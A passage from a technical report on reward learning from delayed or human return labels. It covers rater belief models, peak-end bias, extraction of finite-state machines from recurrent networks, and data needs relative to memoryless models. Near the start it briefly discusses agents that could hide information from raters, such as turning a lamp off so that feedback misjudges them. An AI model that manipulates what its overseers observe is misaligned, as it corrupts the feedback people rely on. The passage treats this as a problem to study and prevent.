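$$0.8x+0.2y=8.$$

The true values, 10 and 0, fit this equation, but so do 5 and 20, which would give the agent a reason to turn the lamp off. Lang and colleagues describe all the return functions that remain possible in such cases. They also ran four small experiments, in which ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the answer.

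Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as "the lamp was on when the agent took the treasure". The return is a weighted sum of these features, which can depend on history. The ambiguity disappears if combinations of the rater's beliefs across observations can reproduce the true features of every possible trajectory. In the lamp example, showing the rater some clips with the lamp visible would meet this condition. They also prove that an inexact model of the rater can suffice if it is flexible enough to represent the true one. They suggest building this model from a large pretrained model, but did not test the idea. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable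 Games*, object that belief models need hand-specified belief states that do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

An agent may limit what people see even when it has the right goal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that when a person and an assistant share a goal but each see only part of the world, the best assistant may still hide something, for example to learn the person's preferences from how they then act. This reason for hiding things disappears if the person can state those preferences directly. *RLHS* (2025) identifies another source of error. People may judge an interaction before its consequences are known, and a lamp sensor would not help with that.

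### Whether to maximise a rater's bias or correct for it

A reward model that recovers exactly how a person forms ratings still doesn't determine what the agent should do with them. Early and colleagues raise this question about the peak-end rule but leave it for others to answer. They argue that the reward model has to represent the bias whatever the answer, because a memoryless model would mix it into the step rewards.

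One example is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. Suppose one holiday has four days worth 6 each, and another has days worth 2, 9, 2 and 7. The first has the higher total, 24 compared with 20, but if customers rate each holiday by the average of its best day and its last day, the first gets 6 and the second gets 8.

The rating is arguably worth maximising because it is the customer's own verdict, and the memory of a holiday lasts longer than the holiday. People also use such memories to decide what to do next, though *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) notes that researchers have studied the peak-end rule's effect on later decisions less than the rule itself. Correcting a rating requires someone to decide which part of it is a mistake. For example, a gymnastics judge who gives extra credit for a clean landing may be applying the rules of the sport.

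The case for correcting is strongest when making an experience worse would lead people to remember it more favourably. In the cold-water experiment described earlier, an agent that maximised the volunteers' evaluations would add the extra 30 seconds of pain. The argument also applies when the rater is not the person affected. A cleaning robot rated from a video may impress the viewer with one spotless room and a tidy finish but leave the rest of the house dirty.

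Correction is difficult because a biased label leaves out information. Under the peak-end rule, moments worth 2, 8 and 4 get a label of 6, but so do moments worth −7, 8 and 4. Labelling each moment in a separate clip would reveal its value, if people judge the moment the same way in isolation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns more generally that comparison labels can vary a great deal while carrying almost no information about what the rater would want after careful thought. No method of analysing the labels can recover that information.

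It may therefore be better to reduce the bias while collecting the labels. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) looped its video clips with no time limit so that participants could review every part, but expected this to reduce the peak-end effect only partially. Changing the kind of feedback may also help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that a bias can distort one kind, such as demonstrations, more than another, so if the bias is known, a robot could request the kind that the bias affects least.

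Developers should also check whether the bias comes from the rater or from the learning method. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports that some deep reinforcement-learning methods overweight peaks because of how they assign credit to past steps. Correcting the labels would not fix a bias of this kind.

For a holiday planner, maximising the remembered experience seems defensible, because the customer keeps the memory and can say whether it is what they want. For a robot whose work other people have to live with, correction seems the better default. In both cases, the most direct evidence would come from showing people the moment-by-moment values beside their overall ratings and asking which the agent should follow.

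## Reading the hidden state and extracting a finite-state machine

To decide whether to maximise a rater's bias or correct for it, people need to know what information the reward model has learned to store. A memoryless model is easy to inspect in a small task. If the state is a position in a square, for example, a map that colours each position by its reward describes the model completely. A recurrent model can give the same position different rewards at different times, so a complete description must also explain what the hidden state represents and what changes it.

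### Plotting the hidden state

Early and colleagues plotted the two numbers in the hidden state, so that each step of a trajectory became a point in a plane. They coloured the points by facts that the model never received, such as whether the agent had the key. For the LSTM with a skip connection, the plots showed the following:

| Task | Arrangement of the hidden states |
|---|---|
| Timer | Time runs along a curve, with few points around step 50, when the treasure changes sign |
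| Moving | Time runs along a curve, which also reflects the treasure's change of direction |
| Key | Separate regions for "no key" and "key", each further divided by the agent's horizontal position |
| Charger | The charge level can be read from the position of the point |
| Lunar Lander | Separate regions for fewer and more than 50 steps on the pad, with few points between them |

The other two LSTMs produced less clearly separated plots, which fits the purpose of the skip connection. However, the model for Key still stored some unnecessary information. The horizontal division in its plot reflects the agent's two possible starting positions, which do not affect the reward.

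For each task, these plots show the best of ten training runs, which Early and colleagues chose by the error on step rewards. That error cannot be computed from human labels. Someone with only human labels also could not colour the points by the true memory, and would have to guess what the uncoloured points meant.

The plots also omit the LSTM's cell state, so two steps plotted at the same point can be followed by steps at different points. A transformer has no hidden state to plot, and its attention weights show which earlier steps affected a reward but not what the model is tracking.

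### Probe trajectories

A plot of ordinary trajectories shows only what happens in them, so Early and colleagues wrote four probe trajectories by hand for each task and followed the hidden state through them. Some probes were ideal solutions, and others contained a specific mistake.

In one Lunar Lander probe, the craft landed correctly but slid off the pad before 50 steps had passed. The hidden state correctly stayed out of the region for a completed landing. In a Moving probe, the agent stood still while the treasure passed over it, and the hidden state moved between the regions for "inside" and "outside" the treasure. In a Charger probe, the hidden state tracked the agent as it moved in and out of the charging zone.

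Other probes exposed weaknesses. In Timer, the hidden state tracked the agent's jumps in and out of the treasure zone less clearly near step 50. A probe also revealed the drift in the Key model described earlier.

Probes are easy to run and need no labels, but each one tests only a single path that someone chose to try. A finite-state machine would cover every path. It has a fixed list of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. For a reward model, the table also gives a reward. Early and colleagues used plots and probes but did not extract a machine.

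### Extracting a machine from the push switch

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure that most earlier work had followed: group the hidden states, record the transitions between groups, and simplify the result. With rewards and a final test added, it has five steps:

1. Run the trained model on many trajectories and record the hidden state before and after every step, the input and the predicted reward.
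2. Group similar hidden states into clusters. Each cluster is a candidate state of the machine.
3. For each cluster and input, find the cluster that most often comes next and the usual reward.
4. Merge clusters that are equivalent, meaning that any continuation earns the same rewards from either of them.
5. Compare the machine with the model on new trajectories.

The GRU unit with hand-set weights from the start of the report is a convenient example because its hidden state is a single number. The value at each step could be any number, so the table cannot have a row for every input. The table can instead use only the press as input and record how the reward depends on the value.

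Over trajectories of up to 20 steps, the hidden state is below 0.001 before the first press, about 0.96 after an odd number of presses, and between about 0.004 and 0.01 after two, four or more. Grouping these numbers into three clusters gives:

| Cluster | Hidden state | Next cluster without a press | Next cluster with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Below 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | About 0.96 | 2 | 3 |
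| 3 | 0.004 to 0.01 | 3 | 2 |

The reward is the value whenever a step ends in cluster 2, and 0 otherwise. Clusters 1 and 3 are therefore equivalent. Without a press, both stay where they are and earn nothing. With a press, both lead to cluster 2 and earn the value. Merging them leaves two states:

| State before the step | Press | State after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (start) | No | Off | 0 |
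| Off | Yes | On | The value |
| On | No | On | The value |
| On | Yes | Off | 0 |

These four rows are the complete rule for the push switch. They give the correct return of 0 for trajectory C, in which the agent presses twice, even if no labelled trajectory contained two presses.

The table would also reveal misplaced credit. If a model had learned to reward the press in trajectory A instead of the value that follows, the second row would show a reward of 5 even for a value of 0, which anyone who knows the task would recognize as a mistake.

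### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the machine reproduces the network. For rewards, a natural measure is the mean squared difference over $n$ new steps,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(r^{\text{machine}}_t-r^{\text{network}}_t\big)^2.$$

For networks that sort sequences into two classes, researchers usually report the share of sequences that the network and the extracted machine put in the same class. For networks that control an agent, they compare the agent's score under the network with its score under the machine. Coverage also matters, because a machine built from recorded transitions may have no entry for a new combination of state and input.

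An extracted machine can have high average fidelity without capturing any of the task. If the agent in Key is rarely in the treasure zone with the key, a machine with one state and a reward of 0 matches a good network on most steps. The test trajectories should therefore include many steps on which memory changes the reward.

### Dividing up the hidden space

Most research on extraction has used networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it according to a hidden rule. Researchers know the true machine in these cases, so they can check the extracted one against it exactly.

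Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each of a network's $N$ neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which splits the hidden space into $q^N$ boxes. Their algorithm starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state and tries every symbol. When it first reaches a box, it adds a new state, represented by the hidden vector that arrived there, and later arrivals at that box only add transitions. The search stops when it finds no new boxes, and a standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. Omlin and Giles increased $q$ from 2 upwards and kept the first machine that classified every training string correctly, which was also the smallest such machine.

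They tested this on a random ten-state machine over strings of 0s and 1s. For each training set, they trained 25 networks with eight neurons. The table gives the average share of misclassified strings:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest machine that fits the training set | Other machines that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
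| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | Up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | Up to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

With enough training data, the extracted machines were much more accurate than the original networks, especially on long strings, because a machine is always in exactly one of its states and cannot drift. With only 100 training strings, the networks did not learn the rule, so the machines extracted from them were also inaccurate.

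The main weakness of this method is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 boxes, but 50 neurons give about $10^{15}$. Later researchers who tried two intervals on networks with at least 50 neurons could not finish an extraction in 1,000 seconds. The partial machines extracted in that time often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

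Wang and colleagues replaced the boxes with k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, $K$. They tested it on the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven small rules for strings of 0s and 1s. For each rule, they trained ten networks and tried every $K$ from 3 to 15. They extracted a correct machine in 75% of these attempts on average, ranging from 50% for the hardest rule to 100% for the easiest.

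Many of the failures came from setting $K$ too low. If one cluster contains both "on" and "off" hidden states of the push switch, a value of 5 without a press sometimes earns 5 and sometimes 0. The machine then appears random even though the network is deterministic. John Kolen had argued in 1994 that extraction might always have this problem, because two nearly identical hidden states can move further and further apart. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a large enough $K$ mostly removed the problem, and the random starting values of the hidden state made little difference. But the rules in these experiments had at most a handful of states.

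One Tomita grammar accepts a string only if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so a network must track whether each count is odd or even. Networks needed about 800 passes through the training data to learn this grammar, compared with about 40 for two of the others. A correct finite-state machine could be extracted only after the network had learned the grammar perfectly. For another grammar, extraction succeeded while the network was still making mistakes.

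### Queries and counterexamples

Clustering requires choosing the number of intervals or clusters in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds a machine from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string is accepted. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the machine gets wrong.

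The trained network supplies the answers. A membership query only requires running it on the string. On the push switch, for example, the queries would show that "press, press" leads to the same state as no steps, because every continuation earns the same rewards after both. They would also show that a single press leads to a different state, because a value of 5 on the next step then earns 5 instead of 0.

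Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough machine by dividing the network's hidden space into regions, starting with very few. They search for strings on which this machine disagrees with the one L\* proposes, and run the network on them. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, the method splits one of its regions. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the proposed machine and the network classify differently, and every state in the proposed machine reflects a difference in the network's behaviour.

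The method extracted the correct machine for all seven Tomita grammars from GRU networks with 100 hidden units per layer, taking under two seconds for each grammar. It also recovered the exact target in 36 of 54 tests on GRUs and LSTMs trained with random rules.

The method's most useful output may be its counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It also found a string of unbalanced brackets that a GRU wrongly accepted, even though the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Random sampling did not find either mistake.

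Applied to a reward model, this would search automatically for probe trajectories. It might have found the drift in the Key model without anyone thinking of the right probe. However, the search can use any sequence of inputs, including one in which the agent jumps across the square in one step, so some of its counterexamples would be impossible in the environment and would not matter for training an agent.

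The method works poorly when the network has learned something complicated. For the email network, it produced a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance before running out of time. Agreement between the two machines also does not prove that either matches the network. In one test, the method accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. L\* does not tolerate noise, so it would treat predicted rewards of 4.98 and 5.01 as different outputs unless they were rounded first.

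### Quantised bottlenecks

Both of these approaches need a short list of input symbols, which a camera image or a robot's joint angles do not provide. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replaced the inputs and the hidden state with discrete codes. They worked with policies, not reward models, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train one small network to compress the hidden state into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the hidden state from the code. Train another to do the same for the features of the input.
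2. Insert both into the original network, so that all information passes through the codes.
3. If performance drops, train the combined network further to match the original network's outputs.
4. Run it, treat every distinct code as a state or an input symbol, record the transitions, and merge equivalent states.

The size of the code affects whether the extracted machine is correct. On the Tomita grammar that resembles two push switches, a code with 8 entries gave a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while a code with 16 entries gave the correct four-state machine.

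On Atari games, the extracted machines were often surprisingly small. For Pong, merging states reduced the machines from between 373 and 383 states to three or four, and the agent kept its perfect score of 21. In the three-state machine, each input led to the same state whatever came before, so the policy didn't use its memory. In Bowling, the policy followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

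The codes failed in two ways in other tests. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423 because the converted network never pressed the button needed to continue after clearing the first board. That moment is rare, so the codes had not learned to preserve it. A reward model could lose a rare but decisive event, such as picking up a key, in the same way. Small errors in the two codes can also add up. In one test with artificial data, Koul and colleagues found that inserting either code alone did no harm, but inserting both reduced accuracy to 98% and produced a machine with 50 states when 10 were enough.

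A small machine can still be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states often combined game situations that look completely different to a person. They therefore kept the unmerged machine, collapsed every stretch without a decision into a single arrow, and removed branches one at a time to test whether the remaining decisions mattered.

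In Pong, one machine chose between three loops according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position. Removing two of the loops did not change the score. On all seven Atari games, every decision was unnecessary in this sense. So a transition in an extracted machine can accurately describe the network and still have no effect on the outcome. One could test a reward model similarly by deleting a transition and checking whether the predicted returns get worse.

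The approach worked less well on harder tasks. For the standard Lunar Lander, the unmerged machines had about 1,400 states, and most of their decisions could not be removed. Merging reduced one of them to 19 states but lowered the agent's score from 205 to 147. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so the resulting machine resembled a list of separate episodes.

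### What would be harder for reward models

All these experiments used networks that classify strings or choose actions. Networks trained on return labels pose additional difficulties, which the tasks of Early and colleagues illustrate.

A few states can't exactly represent memory that varies continuously. In Charger, where the charge rises in steps of 0.02, an exact machine needs 51 states for the charge alone. Timer also needs 51 states to count to step 50, and Moving needs about 80 to cover every combination of the treasure's position and direction. The dial in the toy problems can take any value, so no finite machine can represent it exactly.

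Using fewer states can do more harm than rounding the reward. If each state in Charger covers ten charge levels, nine of every ten charging steps stay in the same state. A machine that keeps only the most frequent transition therefore never leaves the empty-battery state, however long the agent charges. For this kind of memory, a formula such as "add 0.02 per step in the charging zone, up to 1" is shorter and more accurate than a table.

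Choosing the machine's input symbols is also a problem. The Key task needs only three, for the key zone, the treasure zone and elsewhere, but defining them by hand requires knowing where the zones are, which is most of the reward function. Koul and colleagues' codes could separate the zones without that knowledge, but might place their edges imprecisely. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the symbols and the machine without a network, using how an agent's choices depend on the states it has visited, but assumes a finite number of states.

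Drift makes the network and the machine give different rewards on long episodes. After thousands of steps, the hand-set GRU unit gives some reward for a value even with the switch off, while the two-state machine correctly gives 0. Examining only the machine would therefore miss a flaw that the agent could exploit if it is trained on the network's rewards. One solution is to train the agent on the machine's rewards and give it the machine's state as its extra input. This removes the drift but also loses any detail that the machine left out.

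A machine can match the network perfectly and still misrepresent the rater's judgments. Suppose a rater stops counting values after the third press because the agent seems to be playing with the switch, but hardly any labelled trajectory has more than two presses. The network and the machine would agree on every step, but both would be wrong after the third press. Fidelity tests cannot detect this error because they compare the machine only with the network. Comparing the machine's returns with held-out labels can reveal it if some of the held-out trajectories contain enough presses. It may be quicker to show the rater the four rows of the table and ask whether they always hold.

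## Data needs and training stability against memoryless models

A hidden state takes effort to inspect, so it is worth having only if it predicts the labels better than a memoryless model does. Published comparisons disagree about when a hidden state helps, partly because they test two different abilities.

### Late rewards and remembered events

Many benchmarks start with a simulator that gives a memoryless reward at every step. The experimenter hides these rewards and reveals only their total at the end of the episode. Because each label is a sum of memoryless rewards, a memoryless model can fit every label exactly. These delayed-reward benchmarks test credit assignment, which means working out which steps contributed to the total.

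In a memory task, such as the push switch, the reward for a step changes with what happened earlier. A memoryless model then has an error that no amount of data can remove. As a rough guide, the expected errors after training on $N$ labelled trajectories are

$$E_{\text{memoryless}}\approx B+\frac{a}{N},\qquad E_{\text{recurrent}}\approx\frac{b}{N}.$$

Here $B$ is the memoryless model's permanent error, and $a$ and $b$ reflect how much the memoryless and recurrent models each have to learn. The recurrent model also has to learn what to remember, so $b$ is normally larger than $a$. It becomes more accurate than the memoryless model once $N$ exceeds $(b-a)/B$. With $a=500$, $b=5{,}000$ and $B=3$, for example, this takes 1,500 trajectories. On a delayed-reward benchmark, $B$ is zero, so the recurrent model never becomes the more accurate of the two.

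Real learning curves are less regular than the formula implies, but it may help explain why LSTMs beat memoryless networks when trained on thousands of exact returns but lost to them when trained on 100 human comparisons. It does not explain every result, since a transformer beat a memoryless network on AntMaze even when the labels were plain sums.

### Giving every step the same credit

The simplest way to handle a delayed total is to share it equally among the steps. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, set the reward for a state and action to the average return of the past trajectories that contain them:

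$$r(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[G(\xi)\mid (s,a)\in\xi\big].$$

This is the uniform redistribution called IRCR in the bagged-reward experiments. It needs no reward network. In a small environment, a table stores the returns for each state and action. A simulated robot never visits exactly the same state twice, so the program stores each episode's return with all its steps and uses the return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward for each step. The agent's value network then does the averaging, because it gives similar steps similar values.

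Suppose each of 100 steps is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the others. Episodes that contain a particular good step have an average return of 50.5, compared with 49.5 if that step is worthless. The difference of 1 is the step's true value, but the other 99 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 5, so it takes roughly 200 independent episodes of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the agent usually takes a worthless action in the same episodes as a good one, the worthless action also gets credit, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

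Uniform redistribution cannot solve the push switch. Trajectories A and B contain the same two steps, so both steps get the average return, 2.5.

Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of the episode. SAC learned nothing useful from this reward alone. With uniform redistribution, it learned faster on every task than both a method that rewards an agent for resembling its own best episodes and a transformer trained to predict returns. Each result averages five runs. The transformer's results came from its developers, who had none for three of the tasks. The study did not compare the method directly with *RUDDER*.

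A grid-world example shows how such a crude method can work. The agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid and got a reward only after 150 steps, based on its final distance from the goal. The learned rewards became reasonable along the diagonal route to the goal but stayed inaccurate in the two corners away from that route. This did no harm because a good agent doesn't need to go there.

### Predicting the return from a sample of steps

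Equal sharing ignores the differences between steps within an episode. A memoryless network can learn them by minimising the squared error between the label and the sum of its predicted rewards, but each label then requires a calculation for every step of the episode. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduced this cost by choosing a random set $I$ of $K$ steps and scaling up their sum. This is the method called RRD in earlier comparisons:

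$$L_{\text{sample}}=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(G-\frac TK\sum_{t\in I}\hat r_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

The random choice also changes what the network learns. Ren and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\text{sample}}=L_{\text{full}}+\mathbb E\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the squared error using all the steps and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within a trajectory. The extra term penalises uneven rewards. With $K=T$ it disappears. With $K=1$ and episodes of equal length, the best solution is uniform redistribution. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the penalty is 1,000,000 times the variance at $K=1$ and about 14,600 times the variance at $K=64$.

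Some penalty is useful because many sets of step rewards fit the same returns, and the penalty favours the smoothest set. In most of the robot tasks, the version with the penalty learned faster and reached higher scores than the one that subtracted it. Increasing $K$ beyond small values helped only slightly, except on HalfCheetah, where episodes are longest because they never end early.

Over 30 runs per robot task, RRD with $K=64$ generally learned faster than *RUDDER* and uniform redistribution and produced better policies. It also did best in three of four Atari games, with five runs each. Uniform redistribution did best in the fourth, RoadRunner, perhaps because it does not train a reward network on images. The paper reports learning curves instead of a table of final scores, but RRD also did far better than uniform redistribution on Ant in the later bagged-reward tests.

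Ren and colleagues say *RUDDER* did worse because predicting a return from the early part of a long episode is difficult and because its LSTM needs data from the agent's current policy. RRD can also learn from old episodes, because its memoryless reward for a step does not depend on which policy produced that step. However, these tasks favour RRD because the true label is a sum of step rewards, as RRD assumes.

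A recurrent model would benefit less from sampling because it has to read every step to update its hidden state, even if the loss uses only some of the rewards. The penalty can also favour incorrect rewards. For trajectory A of the push switch, the true rewards of 0 and 5 give the correct return, but so do equal rewards of 2.5 and 2.5. With $K=1$, the penalty is 25 for the true rewards and 0 for the equal ones.

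### A Gaussian reward for each step

Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, predict both a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the reward at each step. To get a training target for step $i$, they draw random rewards for all the other steps from their predicted distributions and subtract them from the return. If $\tilde r_i$ is what remains, the loss for the step is

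$$\ell_i=\log\sigma_i+\frac{(\tilde r_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

For example, if the return is 5 and the sampled rewards for the other steps add up to 2, the target is 3. If the predicted mean is 1, the loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ equals the error, 2. Steps with uncertain rewards therefore get a large $\sigma$ and have less influence on training. Fixing $\sigma$ at 1 and training without sampling rewards gives the ordinary squared-error method.

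The Gaussian model beat RRD, the only method it was compared with, on most of the six simulated-robot tasks. Xiao and Jiao attribute this to the Gaussian model's handling of non-Markovian rewards. They cite strong correlations between the rewards of neighbouring steps in several of the tasks, including 0.92 in Hopper and 0.88 in Walker2d.

That correlation is not evidence of memory. A robot running fast at one step is usually still running fast at the next, so a reward for speed is correlated over time even though it depends only on the current state. Conversely, if an agent presses the push switch at random on half of all steps and the values are independent, neighbouring rewards are uncorrelated, but predicting them still requires memory. The Gaussian model's mean and standard deviation depend only on the current state and action, so the model would fail on this task. Its better scores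 probably come from how it handles uncertainty.

### Watch repair

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) includes a comparison that tested how reliably *RUDDER* learns. Agents were trained to decide whether to repair a watch. The agent sees one of four brands and decides at the first step. Its actions over the next 50 steps have no effect, and it learns the resale profit only at the end. By the paper's figures, repairing earns about 3.5 on average for two of the brands and loses about 1.5 for the other two. Random damage in transport changes the result by much more, with a standard deviation of about 11.

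The alternative to *RUDDER* is a causal-discovery method that counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts the agent controls. It then averages the returns that followed each choice at the steps where those parts can change. Training stopped when 95% of the last 750 first decisions were correct.

| Episodes needed, 20 runs each | *RUDDER* | Causal discovery |
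|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,327 | 1,532 |
| Standard deviation | 2,011 | 1,428 |
| Fastest run | 1,603 | 1,196 |
| Slowest run | 10,936 | 7,757 |

Both methods succeeded in every run. All but one of the causal-discovery runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, faster than any *RUDDER* run. The remaining run took 7,757 episodes and accounts for most of that method's standard deviation. Without it, the mean would be about 1,205. *RUDDER*'s times varied much more, with a median of 2,829, so a prediction of its training time on this task could be off by a factor of several.

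The comparison is weaker evidence about causal discovery than the averages suggest. The method has to try both choices at least 60 times for each of the four brands, which takes at least 480 episodes, and the success measure covers another 750. These two rules alone account for most of the 1,200 or so episodes and explain why nearly all the runs finished together. A plain table of average returns for each brand and first decision would contain the same information, but Selvakumar tested neither such a table nor a memoryless return model such as RRD. The *RUDDER* agent was a new implementation with a small LSTM of 16 units.

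The state always shows the brand and whether the agent has repaired the watch, so the task does not require memory. The results show that an LSTM can be slow and unpredictable when it is used only to assign credit for a delayed reward.

### Tasks that require memory

Wang and colleagues define memory demand in their synthetic tasks as the smallest set of past steps needed to predict the next observation and reward. If every reward arrives $k$ steps late, this set includes the step $k$ steps ago, even though the best action does not depend on that step. Memory therefore gave no advantage in the delayed-reward tests described earlier. An agent with memory had to learn to ignore the past, and longer delays generally lowered scores.

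In other tasks in the collection, the agent needs past observations to make good decisions. In the simplest, each observation is a number between 0 and 1. The next number is the sum of the last $k$ numbers with the whole-number part removed, and the agent earns a reward for choosing the interval that will contain it. With $k=2$, for example, 0.7 and 0.6 are followed by 0.3. An agent that sees only the 0.6 cannot do better than chance if the earlier number could be anything.

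Scores fell as $k$ increased, for two learning algorithms and several kinds of memory. Each setting had ten runs of a million steps. Plain recurrent networks did about as well as LSTMs, or slightly better, when the rule was a sum of the numbers, but LSTMs did clearly better in some tests with a sum of squares. The extra weights in an LSTM therefore don't always improve scores. However, these agents received rewards at every step and did not have to infer them from a total.

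For reward models, the most direct evidence still comes from the push switch, the dial and the five larger tasks of Early and colleagues. On the four navigation tasks, the memoryless network's return error was 4 to 216 times that of the skip-connection LSTM. These tests combine both difficulties because the model must discover what to remember while learning from only one number per episode.

### How many labels a recurrent model needs

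Early and colleagues selected 5,000 trajectories, or half a million steps, for each navigation task. For Lunar Lander, they started with 12,000 trajectories and sorted them into categories by time on the pad, whether the craft took off again and time in the hover zone. They kept 9,762 trajectories after limiting each category to 20% of the final set.

The human-preference experiments described earlier used 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset, and each comparison contains much less information than an exact return.

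The paper gives results for only one dataset size per task, so it does not show whether 500 labels would have been enough or whether 50,000 would have removed the remaining errors.

Omlin and Giles's experiments on finite-state machines are a rough substitute, because their recurrent networks also learned what to remember from one label per sequence. With ten times as many training strings, the networks' error on short strings fell from 38% to less than 1%, which is faster than in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training strings. This suggests that a recurrent model may look useless until it has enough data to learn what to remember, and then improve quickly. A robot task could need a very different number of labels, since the network has to interpret continuous positions as well as remember events.

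Anyone with a labelled set can measure this by training recurrent and memoryless models on, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trajectories and comparing their errors on held-out labels. This takes more computing time but no extra labels. If the memoryless model's error levels off while the recurrent model's keeps falling, memory is probably worth adding. If both are still falling, the set is too small to tell.

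### Wrong labels

In their test of label errors, Early and colleagues increased the share of labels swapped between trajectories from zero to one half and trained three copies of each model at each level. They left out Lunar Lander because training took too long.

The skip-connection LSTM usually remained the most accurate model. At least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless network trained on perfect labels, except for the error on step rewards in Timer, where less noise was enough. Early and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of positive and negative rewards, which makes the effect of a swap hard to predict.

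The push switch helps explain this tolerance. If a share $q$ of the labels come from other, random trajectories, the average label for a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$(1-q)\,G(\xi)+q\,\bar G,$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. With equal numbers of A and B and $q=0.3$, a recurrent model with unlimited data learns returns of 4.25 and 0.75 instead of 5 and 0. Its squared error is 0.56, compared with 6.25 for the memoryless model without any noise. Random swaps shrink the differences between trajectories but do not reverse their order, so an agent would still prefer A. With limited data, the network also fits some of the individual mistakes, and its error is larger.

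This test covers only mistakes unrelated to the behaviour being judged, not consistent ones such as always overlooking the second press.

### Training runs that get stuck

Training can fail even with perfect labels. On Lunar Lander, many of the recurrent models stopped improving at a return error of around 2.1, roughly the best the memoryless network achieved. Because the paper divides returns by 100, this corresponds to a typical error of about 145 points. Other recurrent models passed this level and then improved rapidly.

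Early and colleagues left half of all runs out of their averages, and most of those runs had not got past 2.1. The published averages therefore describe successful training, not the expected result of a single run. A stuck run is easy to recognise from its return error, so a developer could discard it and start again. If half of all runs fail, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Each run on this task took up to eight hours.

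The stuck models predicted more negative rewards than the others, although no true reward in this task is below zero. A model that gives −2 to a step worth 0 has to add 2 elsewhere to get the right total, so its rewards become too extreme in both directions. Early and colleagues had already changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, which helped all the recurrent models but did not solve the problem.

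They suggest several further remedies. Setting negative outputs to exactly zero would eliminate them, but a network that starts with only negative outputs would then receive no training signal. Limiting the output to a fixed range requires knowing the largest possible reward. A penalty on the variance of the rewards, like the one in RRD, might also help, but it could spread credit too evenly. The first two remedies also assume that every reward is positive, which nobody can know before learning what a human rater values.

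A memoryless model also avoids instability caused by episode length, because it scores a step the same way however long the episode is. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards from a memoryless network produced better policies than those from Preference Transformer on recorded robot data. The transformer also failed when scoring whole trajectories at once, because they were longer than its training segments and contained sequence positions absent from its training data.

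### The tests side by side

| Task | Label | Models or agents | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (Gangwani and colleagues) | Total at the end | Uniform redistribution, plain SAC, self-imitation, transformer | Uniform redistribution learned fastest on every task | Credit assignment |
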